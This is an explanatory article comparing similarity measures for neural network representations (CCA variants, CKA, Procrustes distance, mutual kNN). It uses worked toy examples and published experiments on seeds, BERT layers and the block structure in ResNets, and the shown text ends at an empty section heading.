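# When a finding that neural networks learn similar representations depends on the similarity measure

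## How can two similarity measures disagree about the same networks?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Training starts from random weights, determined by a seed, and adjusts them until the network's outputs are good. Two networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights, and a given neuron in one usually has no counterpart in the other. According to a convergence claim, these differences are superficial, and separately trained networks come to represent inputs in similar ways.

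Researchers have proposed weaker and stronger versions of the claim that neural networks learn similar representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether it holds for networks with the same design that differ only in random seed. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a much stronger conjecture, that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different media (images, text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If something like this is true, findings about one network's internals should carry over to others, and the agreement between networks would be evidence about the data, or the world, they all learned from.

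Much of the evidence that neural networks learn similar representations consists of scores from a similarity measure, a formula that takes two networks' activations on the same inputs and returns one number. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports that widely used measures often disagree even in the simplest case, when the networks differ only in seed. Much of this disagreement follows directly from how the measures are defined.

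### What each measure compares

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix of a layer's activations on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Below, X and Y are two such matrices for the same n inputs, possibly with different numbers of columns. We assume that each column's average has been subtracted, so every column has mean zero.

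The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so comparing X and Y entry by entry would be pointless. Comparing the networks' outputs would avoid this problem, because the output neuron for "cat" stands for the same class in both networks. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can reach the same outputs through dissimilar representations. A measure of representations therefore needs a list of changes that don't affect its score, called its invariances. These lists differ between measures, and a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by changes on its list.

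**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** has the longest list of the measures here. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it has p correlations, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower representation. The usual score is their average:

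mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Because the weights can take any values, any invertible linear map of X or Y leaves the score unchanged. Such a map can rotate the representation, stretch it a thousandfold along one direction, or shear it. A decent argument for allowing this is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map with its own weights, so the network's outputs need not change.

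Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. The first is that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). CCA discards this information. The second is a theorem: if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score for every full-rank representation. This is because such a map can turn any full-rank matrix into any other of the same size. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, so the problem comes up in practice.

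Two variants of CCA are meant to restore some of the lost information. SVCCA first keeps only the principal components that explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA to them. PWCCA replaces the plain average of the correlations with a weighted one, giving more weight to correlations whose directions account for more of the activations in X. Both variants lose part of CCA's invariance. SVCCA keeps it only for maps that leave the retained components the same, and PWCCA is not exactly invariant even to rotation, because its weights depend on individual neurons.

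**Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA)** starts from the inputs rather than the neurons. For each network, form the n × n table of inner products between rows, XXᵀ and YYᵀ (the raised T marks a transpose). Entry (i, j) records how alike the network represents inputs i and j. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers. The same quantity has a shorter formula, in which ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M:

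linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one positive number, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching a single direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in a way that shows exactly how it departs from CCA:

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Here u₁, u₂, … are the principal components of X, each written as a unit-length pattern across the inputs, and λᵢ is proportional to the variance of component i. The vⱼ and μⱼ are defined the same way for Y. Setting every λ and μ in the numerator to 1 turns it into the sum of the squared canonical correlations. So linear CKA is roughly CCA weighted by variance in both networks, and a direction with a tenth of another's variance in both networks gets a hundredth of its weight.

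*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how much this weighting can matter. One system encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and the other does the reverse. Assume that A and B are uncorrelated and that all neurons respond equally strongly. Every canonical correlation between the systems is then 1, because both hold the same information. Linear CKA is only (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.99² + 0.01²), or about 0.02, because the systems devote almost all of their activity to different signals.

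The name "CKA" also covers more than one formula. The estimator most papers use is biased, so even unrelated representations score above zero, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that such biases can be systematic when there are few inputs and many neurons. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of the two tables (each input's inner product with itself) to zero and corrects the remaining entries so that randomly paired inputs score zero on average. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the choice between the biased and debiased versions can have a large effect on the score.

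**Procrustes distance** asks how well one representation fits on top of the other after the best possible rotation, with reflections allowed:

squared Procrustes distance = min ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 S(XᵀY)

The minimum is over all rotations R, and S(M) is the sum of the singular values of M. For XᵀY, these values measure how strongly the two representations vary together along each pair of matched directions. Ding and colleagues first scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, which removes the effect of uniform scaling and keeps the squared distance between 0, a perfect fit, and 2. Procrustes distance is then unaffected by the same changes as linear CKA. But the numerator of CKA is the sum of the *squares* of those singular values, and squaring reduces the relative weight of the small ones. Weaker directions therefore have more influence on Procrustes distance, so the two measures can rank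 pairs of networks differently.

**Mutual kNN** drops distances altogether once it has used them to find neighbours. For each input i, let Aᵢ be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs in X, and Bᵢ the corresponding set in Y. The score is the average share that the sets have in common:

mutual kNN = (|A₁ ∩ B₁| + … + |Aₙ ∩ Bₙ|) / (n · k)

The score does not change if each input keeps the same k neighbours. Rotation and uniform scaling therefore leave it unchanged, as does any distortion, even a large one, that keeps the distances in the same order. Linear maps in general can change it, because stretching one direction can bring different inputs close together. If one shuffles the pairing of inputs between the two networks, each neighbour in Aᵢ has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being in Bᵢ, which is the chance baseline for the score. Huh and colleagues chose this measure because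 they considered CKA's definition of alignment too strict for their purpose. Exactly how a network relates two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | What drives the score |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Which patterns across inputs the neurons can jointly produce |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Inner products between inputs, mostly along high-variance directions |
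| Procrustes distance (after scaling) | Rotation, uniform scaling | The mismatch left after the best rotation |
| Mutual kNN | Anything that preserves each input's k nearest neighbours | The identity of those neighbours |

### Five inputs and two answers

A small example shows how CKA and mutual kNN can conflict. Suppose two networks each have a single neuron, and five inputs produce activations X = (0, 1, 10, 11, 100) in one network and Y = (0, 10, 1, 11, 100) in the other. The only difference is that the activations for inputs 2 and 3 are swapped.

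With one neuron per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. Both lists have mean 24.4, and subtracting it gives (−24.4, −23.4, −14.4, −13.4, 75.6) for X and (−24.4, −14.4, −23.4, −13.4, 75.6) for Y. The squares sum to 7245.2 in each list, and the products of matching entries sum to 7164.2. The correlation is therefore 7164.2 / 7245.2 = 0.989, and its square is about 0.98, so the two networks are close to identical by this measure.

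For mutual kNN take k = 1 and plain distance. (Cosine similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues give as the usual choice, cannot separate positive numbers on a line.) The nearest neighbours are:

| Input | Value in X | Nearest in X | Value in Y | Nearest in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 4 |

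Only input 5 has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mutual kNN is 1/5 = 0.2. This is below the chance baseline of 1/4 = 0.25, the average score from pairing the inputs at random.

Input 5 is responsible for the high CKA. It supplies about 80% of the sum of products (75.6² = 5715 out of 7164). It also raises the mean to 24.4, which puts the other four inputs below the mean in both networks and makes their products positive too. Rearranging the first four values of Y in any order never brings CKA below 0.94. Without input 5, the mean drops to 5.5, inputs 2 and 3 each fall on opposite sides of it in the two networks, the correlation becomes 20/101, and CKA falls to about 0.04. In some real networks, a few inputs dominate the activations in much the same way.

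Mutual kNN can also be at its maximum when CKA is not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change of all distances that preserves their order leaves every neighbour set intact and can still lower CKA. Let Z = (0, 1, 10, 11, 23), which is X with input 5 moved from 100 to 23. The move doesn't change the order of the distances between inputs, so mutual kNN between X and Z is 1 for every k, but their CKA is 0.81.

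| Comparison | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mutual kNN (k = 1) | Its chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| X with Y, input 5 removed | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.33 |
| X with Z | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |

CCA and Procrustes distance agree with CKA here only because, with a single neuron, all three are functions of the same correlation. They can disagree when there are several directions to weigh, as in the example with signals A and B.

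Because CKA takes all the distances into account, it is a more demanding test of exact agreement than comparing neighbours. In Shi and colleagues' ordering of criteria by strength, two representations whose distances match up to a common scale (a linear CKA of exactly 1) share all their neighbours, but shared neighbours do not guarantee matching distances. A CKA close to 1 does not guarantee shared neighbours. Even at 0.98, four out of five inputs can have different nearest neighbours in the two representations.

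Changing a measure's settings can affect the result as much as switching to a different measure. At k = 2, mutual kNN between X and Y rises to 0.7, against a chance baseline of 0.5, so the measure puts this pair of networks below chance at one value of k and above chance at the next.

### Three kinds of reversal

A published conclusion about convergence can fail in three ways when the measure or setting changes. Each calls for a different response, and all three occur in the toy networks.

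Two measures can disagree about which network is more similar to X. By linear CKA, Y is more similar to X than Z is, with a score of 0.98 against 0.81. Mutual kNN at k = 1 reverses the order, with 0.2 for Y and 1 for Z. Such reversals are most damaging to rankings. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points to research comparing networks with brains, where the choice of measure can profoundly change which models match best.

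A similarity found in one measurement can disappear in another. The claim that X and Y are similar rests on a CKA of 0.98, which falls to 0.04 when CKA is recomputed on four of the five inputs. This removes the evidence that the networks are similar without providing evidence that they are different. They may or may not be alike in some respect that nobody has measured yet.

*The effect stays but means something else.* The CKA of 0.98 for all five inputs is evidence that both networks put input 5 far from the other four, but it is hardly evidence of how they arrange those four. This is probably the easiest reversal to miss, because replication, the usual check on a surprising number, will confirm the 0.98 every time.

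### Which measure is wrong?

The CKA and mutual kNN scores for X and Y are both correct, but they measure different things. CKA is better for testing whether the two networks pick out the same unusual input, and mutual kNN is better for testing whether they group the ordinary inputs alike. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing neural network representations, call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

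Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that varying a choice is enough to show that it changes a conclusion, but showing that the conclusion is wrong requires a reference from outside the comparison. For speech, they used the positions of a language's vowels on a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Phoneticians measure these resonances from the sound wave, without using any of the models under study. Khaous and Wisniewski tested twenty-seven representations of speech across fifteen languages against this layout, and asked how much better pre-trained audio models recover it than simple spectral features do.

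The sign and order of magnitude of that advantage stayed the same under CKA, Procrustes distance and a third measure, which correlates the two tables of pairwise distances. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, had a much larger effect. On average, it shifted the difference between two representations' scores by 0.146, while the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Changing the number of categories made almost no difference. This is one domain with an unusually clean reference, so the measure may matter more elsewhere. Still, the result fits the five-input example, where dropping one input changed CKA more than most changes of formula could, and it suggests that an apparent disagreement between measures may come from a difference in inputs.

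Few domains have a reference as convenient as the vowel plane, so other researchers have looked for substitutes. Ding and colleagues use behaviour. They argue that a good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. PWCCA and CKA each fail a different one of their first two tests, so this reference does not simply favour one of the established measures. Using it also requires a judgement about which behaviours matter.

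Scoring measures by how well they tell kinds of model apart is a less suitable substitute, at least for the present question. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) judges measures on artificial networks by whether they separate models with different architectures or training methods and group those with the same ones. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also tests how well measures separate families of models, and finds that stricter measures do better. It acknowledges that representations may sometimes converge across families. That caveat is minor for many purposes, but it comes close to disqualifying the test for a study of convergence, because the test favors the measures least likely to report that two families have become alike.

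## Do the same layers match in networks trained from different seeds?

The weakest convergence claim is that networks differing only in seed learn similar representations. If it fails, claims about networks with different designs or different data are unlikely to hold. Early studies suggested that it mostly fails, at least in the middle layers. When researchers later used a different measure, corresponding layers in one kind of network matched almost perfectly.

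### From neurons to layers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared neurons one at a time. They correlated the neurons of one network with those of another, looked for the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averaged the correlations of the pairs. This average is high only if the two networks divide information among individual neurons in the same way, so two networks that hold the same information but spread it differently over their neurons could score poorly.

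Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) dropped this requirement in *SVCCA*, which compares whole layers up to linear maps. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced PWCCA to make the score less sensitive to small perturbations. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for pairs of neuron groups, one from each network, where any neuron in either group can be closely approximated by a weighted sum of neurons in the other. In intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small.

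Kornblith and colleagues thought the results from Raghu's and Wang's teams suggested that the intermediate layers of networks trained from different seeds have little in common. They expected these networks to be similar and believed a good measure should show it.

### The layer-identification test

Kornblith and colleagues took two networks that differed only in seed, chose a layer in one, and found the most similar layer in the other. If the similarity measure works, this should be the layer at the same position. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure identified the right layer. Each network has ten layers, leaving nine candidates without the output layer, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

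| Measure | Correct layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3 |

Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance that a linear fit from the other layer explains. RBF CKA replaces the inner product of two inputs with a similarity that decreases with their distance. The width, set as a fraction of the median distance, controls how quickly it decreases.

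Linear CKA matches layers far more accurately than the CCA family does. PWCCA's accuracy of 11.1% is what one would get by always naming the same layer, and none of the variance thresholds that Kornblith and colleagues tried for SVCCA recovered the layer structure. But CKA's accuracy depends on how it is computed. Removing the denominator, which corrects for how large a layer's activations are, lowers accuracy from 99.3% to 22.2%, and using a narrow RBF width lowers it by almost 20 points.

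The test is more informative when a measure passes than when it fails. A measure would be unlikely to pick the right layer 99% of the time if the layers had nothing in common. But a low score could mean either that the measure is poor or that the layers don't correspond, contrary to what the test assumes. Passing also shows only that the right layer is more similar than the other eight, so the two matched layers could still differ greatly.

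CKA's lead did not carry over to Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and tested how often each measure correctly matched the twelve encoder sublayers across networks. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and all the measures did much better. PWCCA was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four points within a sublayer where the researchers recorded activations (88.5% versus 78.6%, 96.1% versus 86.0%, and 87.0% versus 73.6%), and less accurate at the other (88.9% versus 95.6%). The Transformer results alone would give little reason to abandon the CCA family.

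### Why CCA can lose the correspondence

Ding and colleagues suggest that the cause is weak directions, along which activations vary little. Different seeds add different noise to these directions, while successive layers of one network tend to preserve them. CCA weights weak and strong directions equally.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, ten strong (variance 100) and ninety weak (variance 1). Layer 7 of network A shares all ten strong directions with layer 7 of network B, but none of the weak ones. Layer 6 in each network has five of these strong directions, five unrelated strong ones, and the same weak directions as layer 7 of its own network.

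| Layer 7 of A compared with | Shared strong directions | Shared weak directions | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 of B | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.17 |
| Layer 6 of B | 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Layer 6 of A | 5 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Under CCA, layer 7 of network A is far more similar to the previous layer of A than to the corresponding layer of network B. Under both CKA and Procrustes distance, it is more similar to the corresponding layer of B.

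CCA does still rank layer 7 of B above layer 6 of B, so it would pass the layer-identification test here. But the margin is only 0.05, and a difference in layer width can easily outweigh it. Suppose we shuffle the pairing of inputs. Combining Kornblith and colleagues' conversion between CCA and CKA with the chance baseline for CKA in Shi and colleagues gives:

chance baseline of mean squared CCA = p / (n − 1)

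Here n is the number of inputs and p is the number of neurons in the wider layer, assuming no neuron is a linear combination of the others. With 1,000 inputs, the baseline is about 0.10 for two layers of 100 neurons and about 0.20 if one has 200. The extra width alone raises the baseline by about 0.10, which is twice the margin in the example.

The baseline reaches 1 when p = n − 1, where CCA can no longer distinguish representations. The problem grows gradually as p approaches n, so it also affects layers with fewer neurons than inputs.

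This probably explains much of the difference between the two architectures. The convolutional networks have layers of different sizes, while the Transformers' sublayers all have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues also compared the Transformers on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in a sublayer.

### Two tests on BERT

Ding and colleagues tested whether each measure is unaffected by a change of seed and whether it responds to deleted information. Both tests used BERT base, a Transformer language model with twelve layers of 768 neurons each, run on sentences from a standard language-understanding dataset.

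The seed test used five pairs of BERT models that differed in pre-training seed. The distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both models was averaged over the pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of the other model than from *any* layer of its own, including the first and the last. By CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance did slightly worse than CKA, since layers had to be four or five apart before the difference in depth outweighed the difference in seed.

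This is consistent with PWCCA's good results on translation Transformers, because layer identification compares a layer only with the layers of the other network, while the seed test also compares it with the other layers of its own network. In the example above, CCA passes layer identification but fails the seed test on the same three numbers.

In the deletion test, Ding and colleagues removed principal components from one layer of BERT, smallest first. They called the damage detectable once the distance between the damaged and original representations exceeded the average distance between two seeds. To see how much the damage mattered, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to judge from the representation whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. On the intact last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

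| Measure | Components deleted before the damage is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing almost all of a BERT layer's components eliminates more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, but by CKA the layer is still closer to the original than the same layer from another seed is. Similarly, in the example above, deleting all ninety weak directions from layer 7 of A leaves it with a CKA of 0.9996 to the original, higher than the 0.9991 between the original and layer 7 of B.

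PWCCA and CKA thus fail opposite tests for much the same reason. CKA weights directions by their variance, which makes it insensitive to noise from the seed but also to useful information in directions with less variance. A measure can therefore be excellent at matching layers and poor at detecting whether two layers support the same tasks. The layer-identification test doesn't check the second ability, so passing it is not enough to justify reading a high CKA between seeds as evidence that the networks learned the same things.

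### Which differences between seeds matter?

Both BERT tests rest on intuitions, and the one behind the seed test is questionable, because a measure should put some distance between two networks that behave differently, even if they differ only in seed. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark based on measured behaviour instead. They collected representations that differ in seed, layer or deleted components, and used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its gap in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gap.

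| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes distance | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on questions and answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
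| BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image networks: seed and layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image networks: seed and layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image networks: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

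(The dashes mark cases with more neurons than inputs, where Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA.)

CKA does best when layers vary and PWCCA does best when components are removed, as the two BERT tests would suggest. Procrustes distance is always close to the best measure and has the highest average on the language tasks, 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. I would not read much into this ranking, because the gaps are small and a different mix of tasks could reorder the averages. Depth also explains much of the high correlation in the rows where layers vary, since it changes both accuracy and distance.

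The row on fine-tuning seeds is more interesting for convergence. It uses 100 BERT models that started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. They had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but on sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference from representations of *ordinary* sentences. PWCCA did best, followed by Procrustes distance and then CKA, and Ding and colleagues found that both gaps were statistically significant at most layers. So some of the seed sensitivity that counts against PWCCA in the layer tests reflects real differences in behaviour.

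None of the measures does well when the networks differ only in their random seeds, including the seed for pre-training (or, for images, for training from scratch). Two networks can score as similar on any of them and still differ noticeably on unfamiliar data.

### Training can decide whether seeds agree

Shi and colleagues show that the amount of agreement between two seeds can also depend on a routine choice in training. Their network, a linear autoencoder, compressed an input x of 16 numbers into a code Ex of 4 numbers and reconstructed the input as WEx, where E and W are weight matrices.

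The data don't fully determine the code. For any invertible matrix V, replacing the encoder E with VE and the decoder W with WV⁻¹ changes the code but not the reconstruction. The best solutions on a given dataset differ only by such a V, which can rotate the code, stretch it, or both. Rotation doesn't affect CKA or mutual kNN, but stretching can, so agreement between seeds depends on what determines the stretching.

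With plain gradient descent, the seed decides it. In the limit of very small steps, EEᵀ and WᵀW always change by the same amount, so the difference between them, C = EEᵀ − WᵀW, keeps its starting value throughout training. For each eigenvalue λ of C, the trained code's variance has one direction stretched by a factor of

f(λ) = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

compared with a solution in which E and W are balanced (C = 0). An eigenvalue of 0 gives a factor of 1, so no stretching. Eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5 give 2 and ½, so one direction is stretched four times as much as the other. In the runs closest to this limit, the median ratio between the most and least stretched directions was 4.66, and the theory predicted 4.67. A new seed means a new C, and more data does nothing to change that.

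Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the seed's influence. The penalty is smallest when E and W are balanced, and balanced solutions differ only by a rotation.

Shi and colleagues trained 48 pairs of autoencoders on each of three dataset sizes (256, 4,096 and 65,536 examples), plus 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data. They counted a pair as agreeing by CKA if it scored at least 0.99, and by neighbours if mutual kNN at k = 10 was at least 0.95. With plain gradient descent, no pair met either criterion at any size, even with infinite data. With weight decay, at least 47 of the 48 pairs met both criteria at 4,096 and 65,536 examples. With 256 examples, no pair agreed by neighbours, however it was trained.

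The thresholds are strict, so the finding that not one pair matched makes the networks seem less alike than they are. At 65,536 examples, the pairs trained by plain gradient descent had an average CKA of about 0.85 and shared about 72% of their nearest neighbours. The theorem guarantees failure only when the CKA threshold is strict enough, and it gives no value for that threshold, so the experimenters chose 0.99 themselves. With a looser threshold, the same runs could have counted as evidence of convergence.

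With 4,096 or more examples, the codes of paired autoencoder runs reliably had canonical correlations close to 1 under every training method, meaning that they could produce nearly the same patterns across inputs. The runs learned the same four-dimensional space but stretched it differently. CCA is usually criticized for ignoring stretching, but here that makes it the right measure for detecting what the runs share.

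To test how much of this holds for ordinary networks, Shi and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a large set of CIFAR-like images. Each network ended in two linear layers, so the nine numbers between those layers have the same freedom as the autoencoder's code. They recorded their predictions before running the experiment and compared 96 pairs for each training method.

| Prediction | Result at 250,000 images |
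|---|---|
| With weight decay, the codes agree | Held: 96 of 96 pairs agreed by every criterion |
| Without weight decay, agreement on neighbours is unreliable | Failed: 96 of 96 pairs agreed |
| Starting from small weights makes agreement reliable | Failed: 82 of 96 pairs agreed on relative distances and 86 of 96 by CKA, too few to count as reliable |

The second prediction failed, but the test used a very low threshold for agreement. The threshold was based on how much the outputs of separately trained networks differed, and a pair passed if it shared 16% of its nearest neighbours. Without weight decay, the outputs of two runs shared 19% on average. The result therefore shows that the codes are about as consistent as the outputs, but it is hardly evidence that the codes agree closely.

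In a follow-up experiment, the imbalance inherited from the seed made the codes differ more in their distances. But momentum, which most practical training uses, also created an imbalance during training, and its effect was about five times as large. At 250,000 images, 71% of the extra disagreement under momentum came from a stretch shared by all the runs, which magnified differences already present in the outputs. The seed was therefore not the main source of the extra disagreement. The mechanism from the autoencoder operates in these networks, but its effect is fairly small. Weight decay removed the extra disagreement on distances in both settings.

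### What two seeds have in common

Kornblith and colleagues also found that convolutional networks trained from different seeds share far fewer large principal components than they have neurons. In the layer just before the output, about ten directions matched, the same as the number of classes.

This could mean that the networks share only the class labels, but CKA computed within each class and then averaged was similar to CKA on all the images, so the networks also agree on how images of the same class relate to one another. Trained networks were also much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, so a shared architecture alone does not explain the match.

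If agreement is mostly limited to strong directions, the early negative results and the 99.3% figure can both be right. Wang and colleagues required a group of neurons in one network to reproduce each neuron in the other, including what that neuron carries along weak, low-variance directions. Few neurons would pass this test if those directions depend on the seed. The interpretation of such results changed in 2019. They are good evidence that much of what a layer carries along weak directions differs between seeds, but not that the networks have learned unrelated things.

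There is good evidence that, in small image classifiers and Transformer encoders, a layer resembles its counterpart in a network trained from another seed more than it resembles that network's other layers. This result depends on the similarity measure in the convolutional networks, but not much in the Transformers. It is much less clear that the counterparts are interchangeable. The deletion test shows that weaker directions can hold information a probe uses, and BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs even when their ordinary accuracy is almost the same.

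## Do wide and deep networks contain a block of nearly identical layers?

After linear CKA matched layers well across seeds, researchers used it to compare layers within a single network. Kornblith and colleagues had already mapped these similarities for convolutional networks of different depths. They reported that the maps can reveal pathological layers, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer was consistent with the maps.

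In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare layers in a large family of networks. They found that the bigger networks contain a long run of consecutive layers that are nearly identical according to CKA, and called this the block structure. Taken at face value, this suggests that most layers in the block are redundant, since each one barely changes its input. It also suggests that large networks agree with each other less than small ones do, since the blocks of two networks trained from different seeds are highly dissimilar according to CKA. Both conclusions rely on CKA scores that turned out to depend on a small share of the images.

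### How the block appears

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets, which are convolutional networks built from residual units. Each unit computes a change to its input and adds it to that input through a skip connection, so information can pass through the unit unchanged. The units form three stages of equal depth. Some networks had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, and others had 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. They used ten seeds for each design and trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes.

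For each network, Nguyen and colleagues computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers on the test images and plotted the scores as a heatmap, with layers in order along both axes. A small ResNet produces a checkerboard, because representations just after a skip connection resemble each other more than they resemble those inside a unit. Deeper or wider networks also show a large bright square of high scores, mostly in the last two stages. The square appears in wide networks without skip connections too. The scores come from a debiased estimator averaged over batches of 256 images, so the upward bias of ordinary CKA doesn't explain the square.

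Whether the block appears depends on the amount of training data as well as the network's size. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same designs on fewer images, narrower and shallower networks also developed a block. They concluded that the block arises when a network's capacity is large relative to its training data. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but standard-width networks had to be deeper to develop a block on CIFAR-100, so the researchers added networks with 218 and 224 layers.

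They also plotted heatmaps for five seeds of one deep design and five of one wide design. All ten networks had a block, though its size and position varied. For small networks without a block, a heatmap comparing layers across two seeds looks much like one comparing layers within a single network. For large networks, layers outside the block are somewhat similar across seeds, but layers inside it are highly dissimilar. Wide and deep networks without a block match at the same proportional depth, so a layer halfway through one resembles a layer halfway through the other. This correspondence doesn't hold for layers inside a block.

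### One direction carries the block

Because linear CKA weights principal components by their variance, only one term of its formula matters when the first component of each layer has nearly all the variance:

linear CKA ≈ (u₁ · v₁)²

CKA then measures whether the first components of the two layers follow the same pattern across the inputs, and almost nothing else.

Nguyen and colleagues found that this is what happens in the block. The first component explains most of the variance in the block's layers, but only a small fraction of the variance in the layers of networks without a block. A heatmap of (u₁ · v₁)² alone shows a similar bright square. The square nearly disappeared when they removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, while the heatmaps of small networks hardly changed.

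They also checked whether the layers in the block had become linear. The networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, so a layer whose neurons always received positive inputs would be linear. But zero outputs were about as common inside the block as outside it, so each layer still transforms its input nonlinearly. CKA reflects little of that transformation if it happens outside the first component.

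### Can the layers be deleted?

Two further tests did not use CKA. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to predict an image's class. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but in networks with one, it improved little from the start of the block to its end.

In the second test, Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual units one at a time, starting from the end of each stage. They kept the skip connections so the signal could bypass the missing units. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, unlike in networks without one. The drop in accuracy also appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was in a given seed. They suggested that the block could indicate redundant parts of a network, which might be useful for compressing it.

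This is better evidence for redundancy than the heatmaps, because test accuracy counts every image equally. It still doesn't show that the layers are nearly identical. A unit can change a representation substantially and still be dispensable if later layers make no use of the change or can work without it.

### The images behind the component

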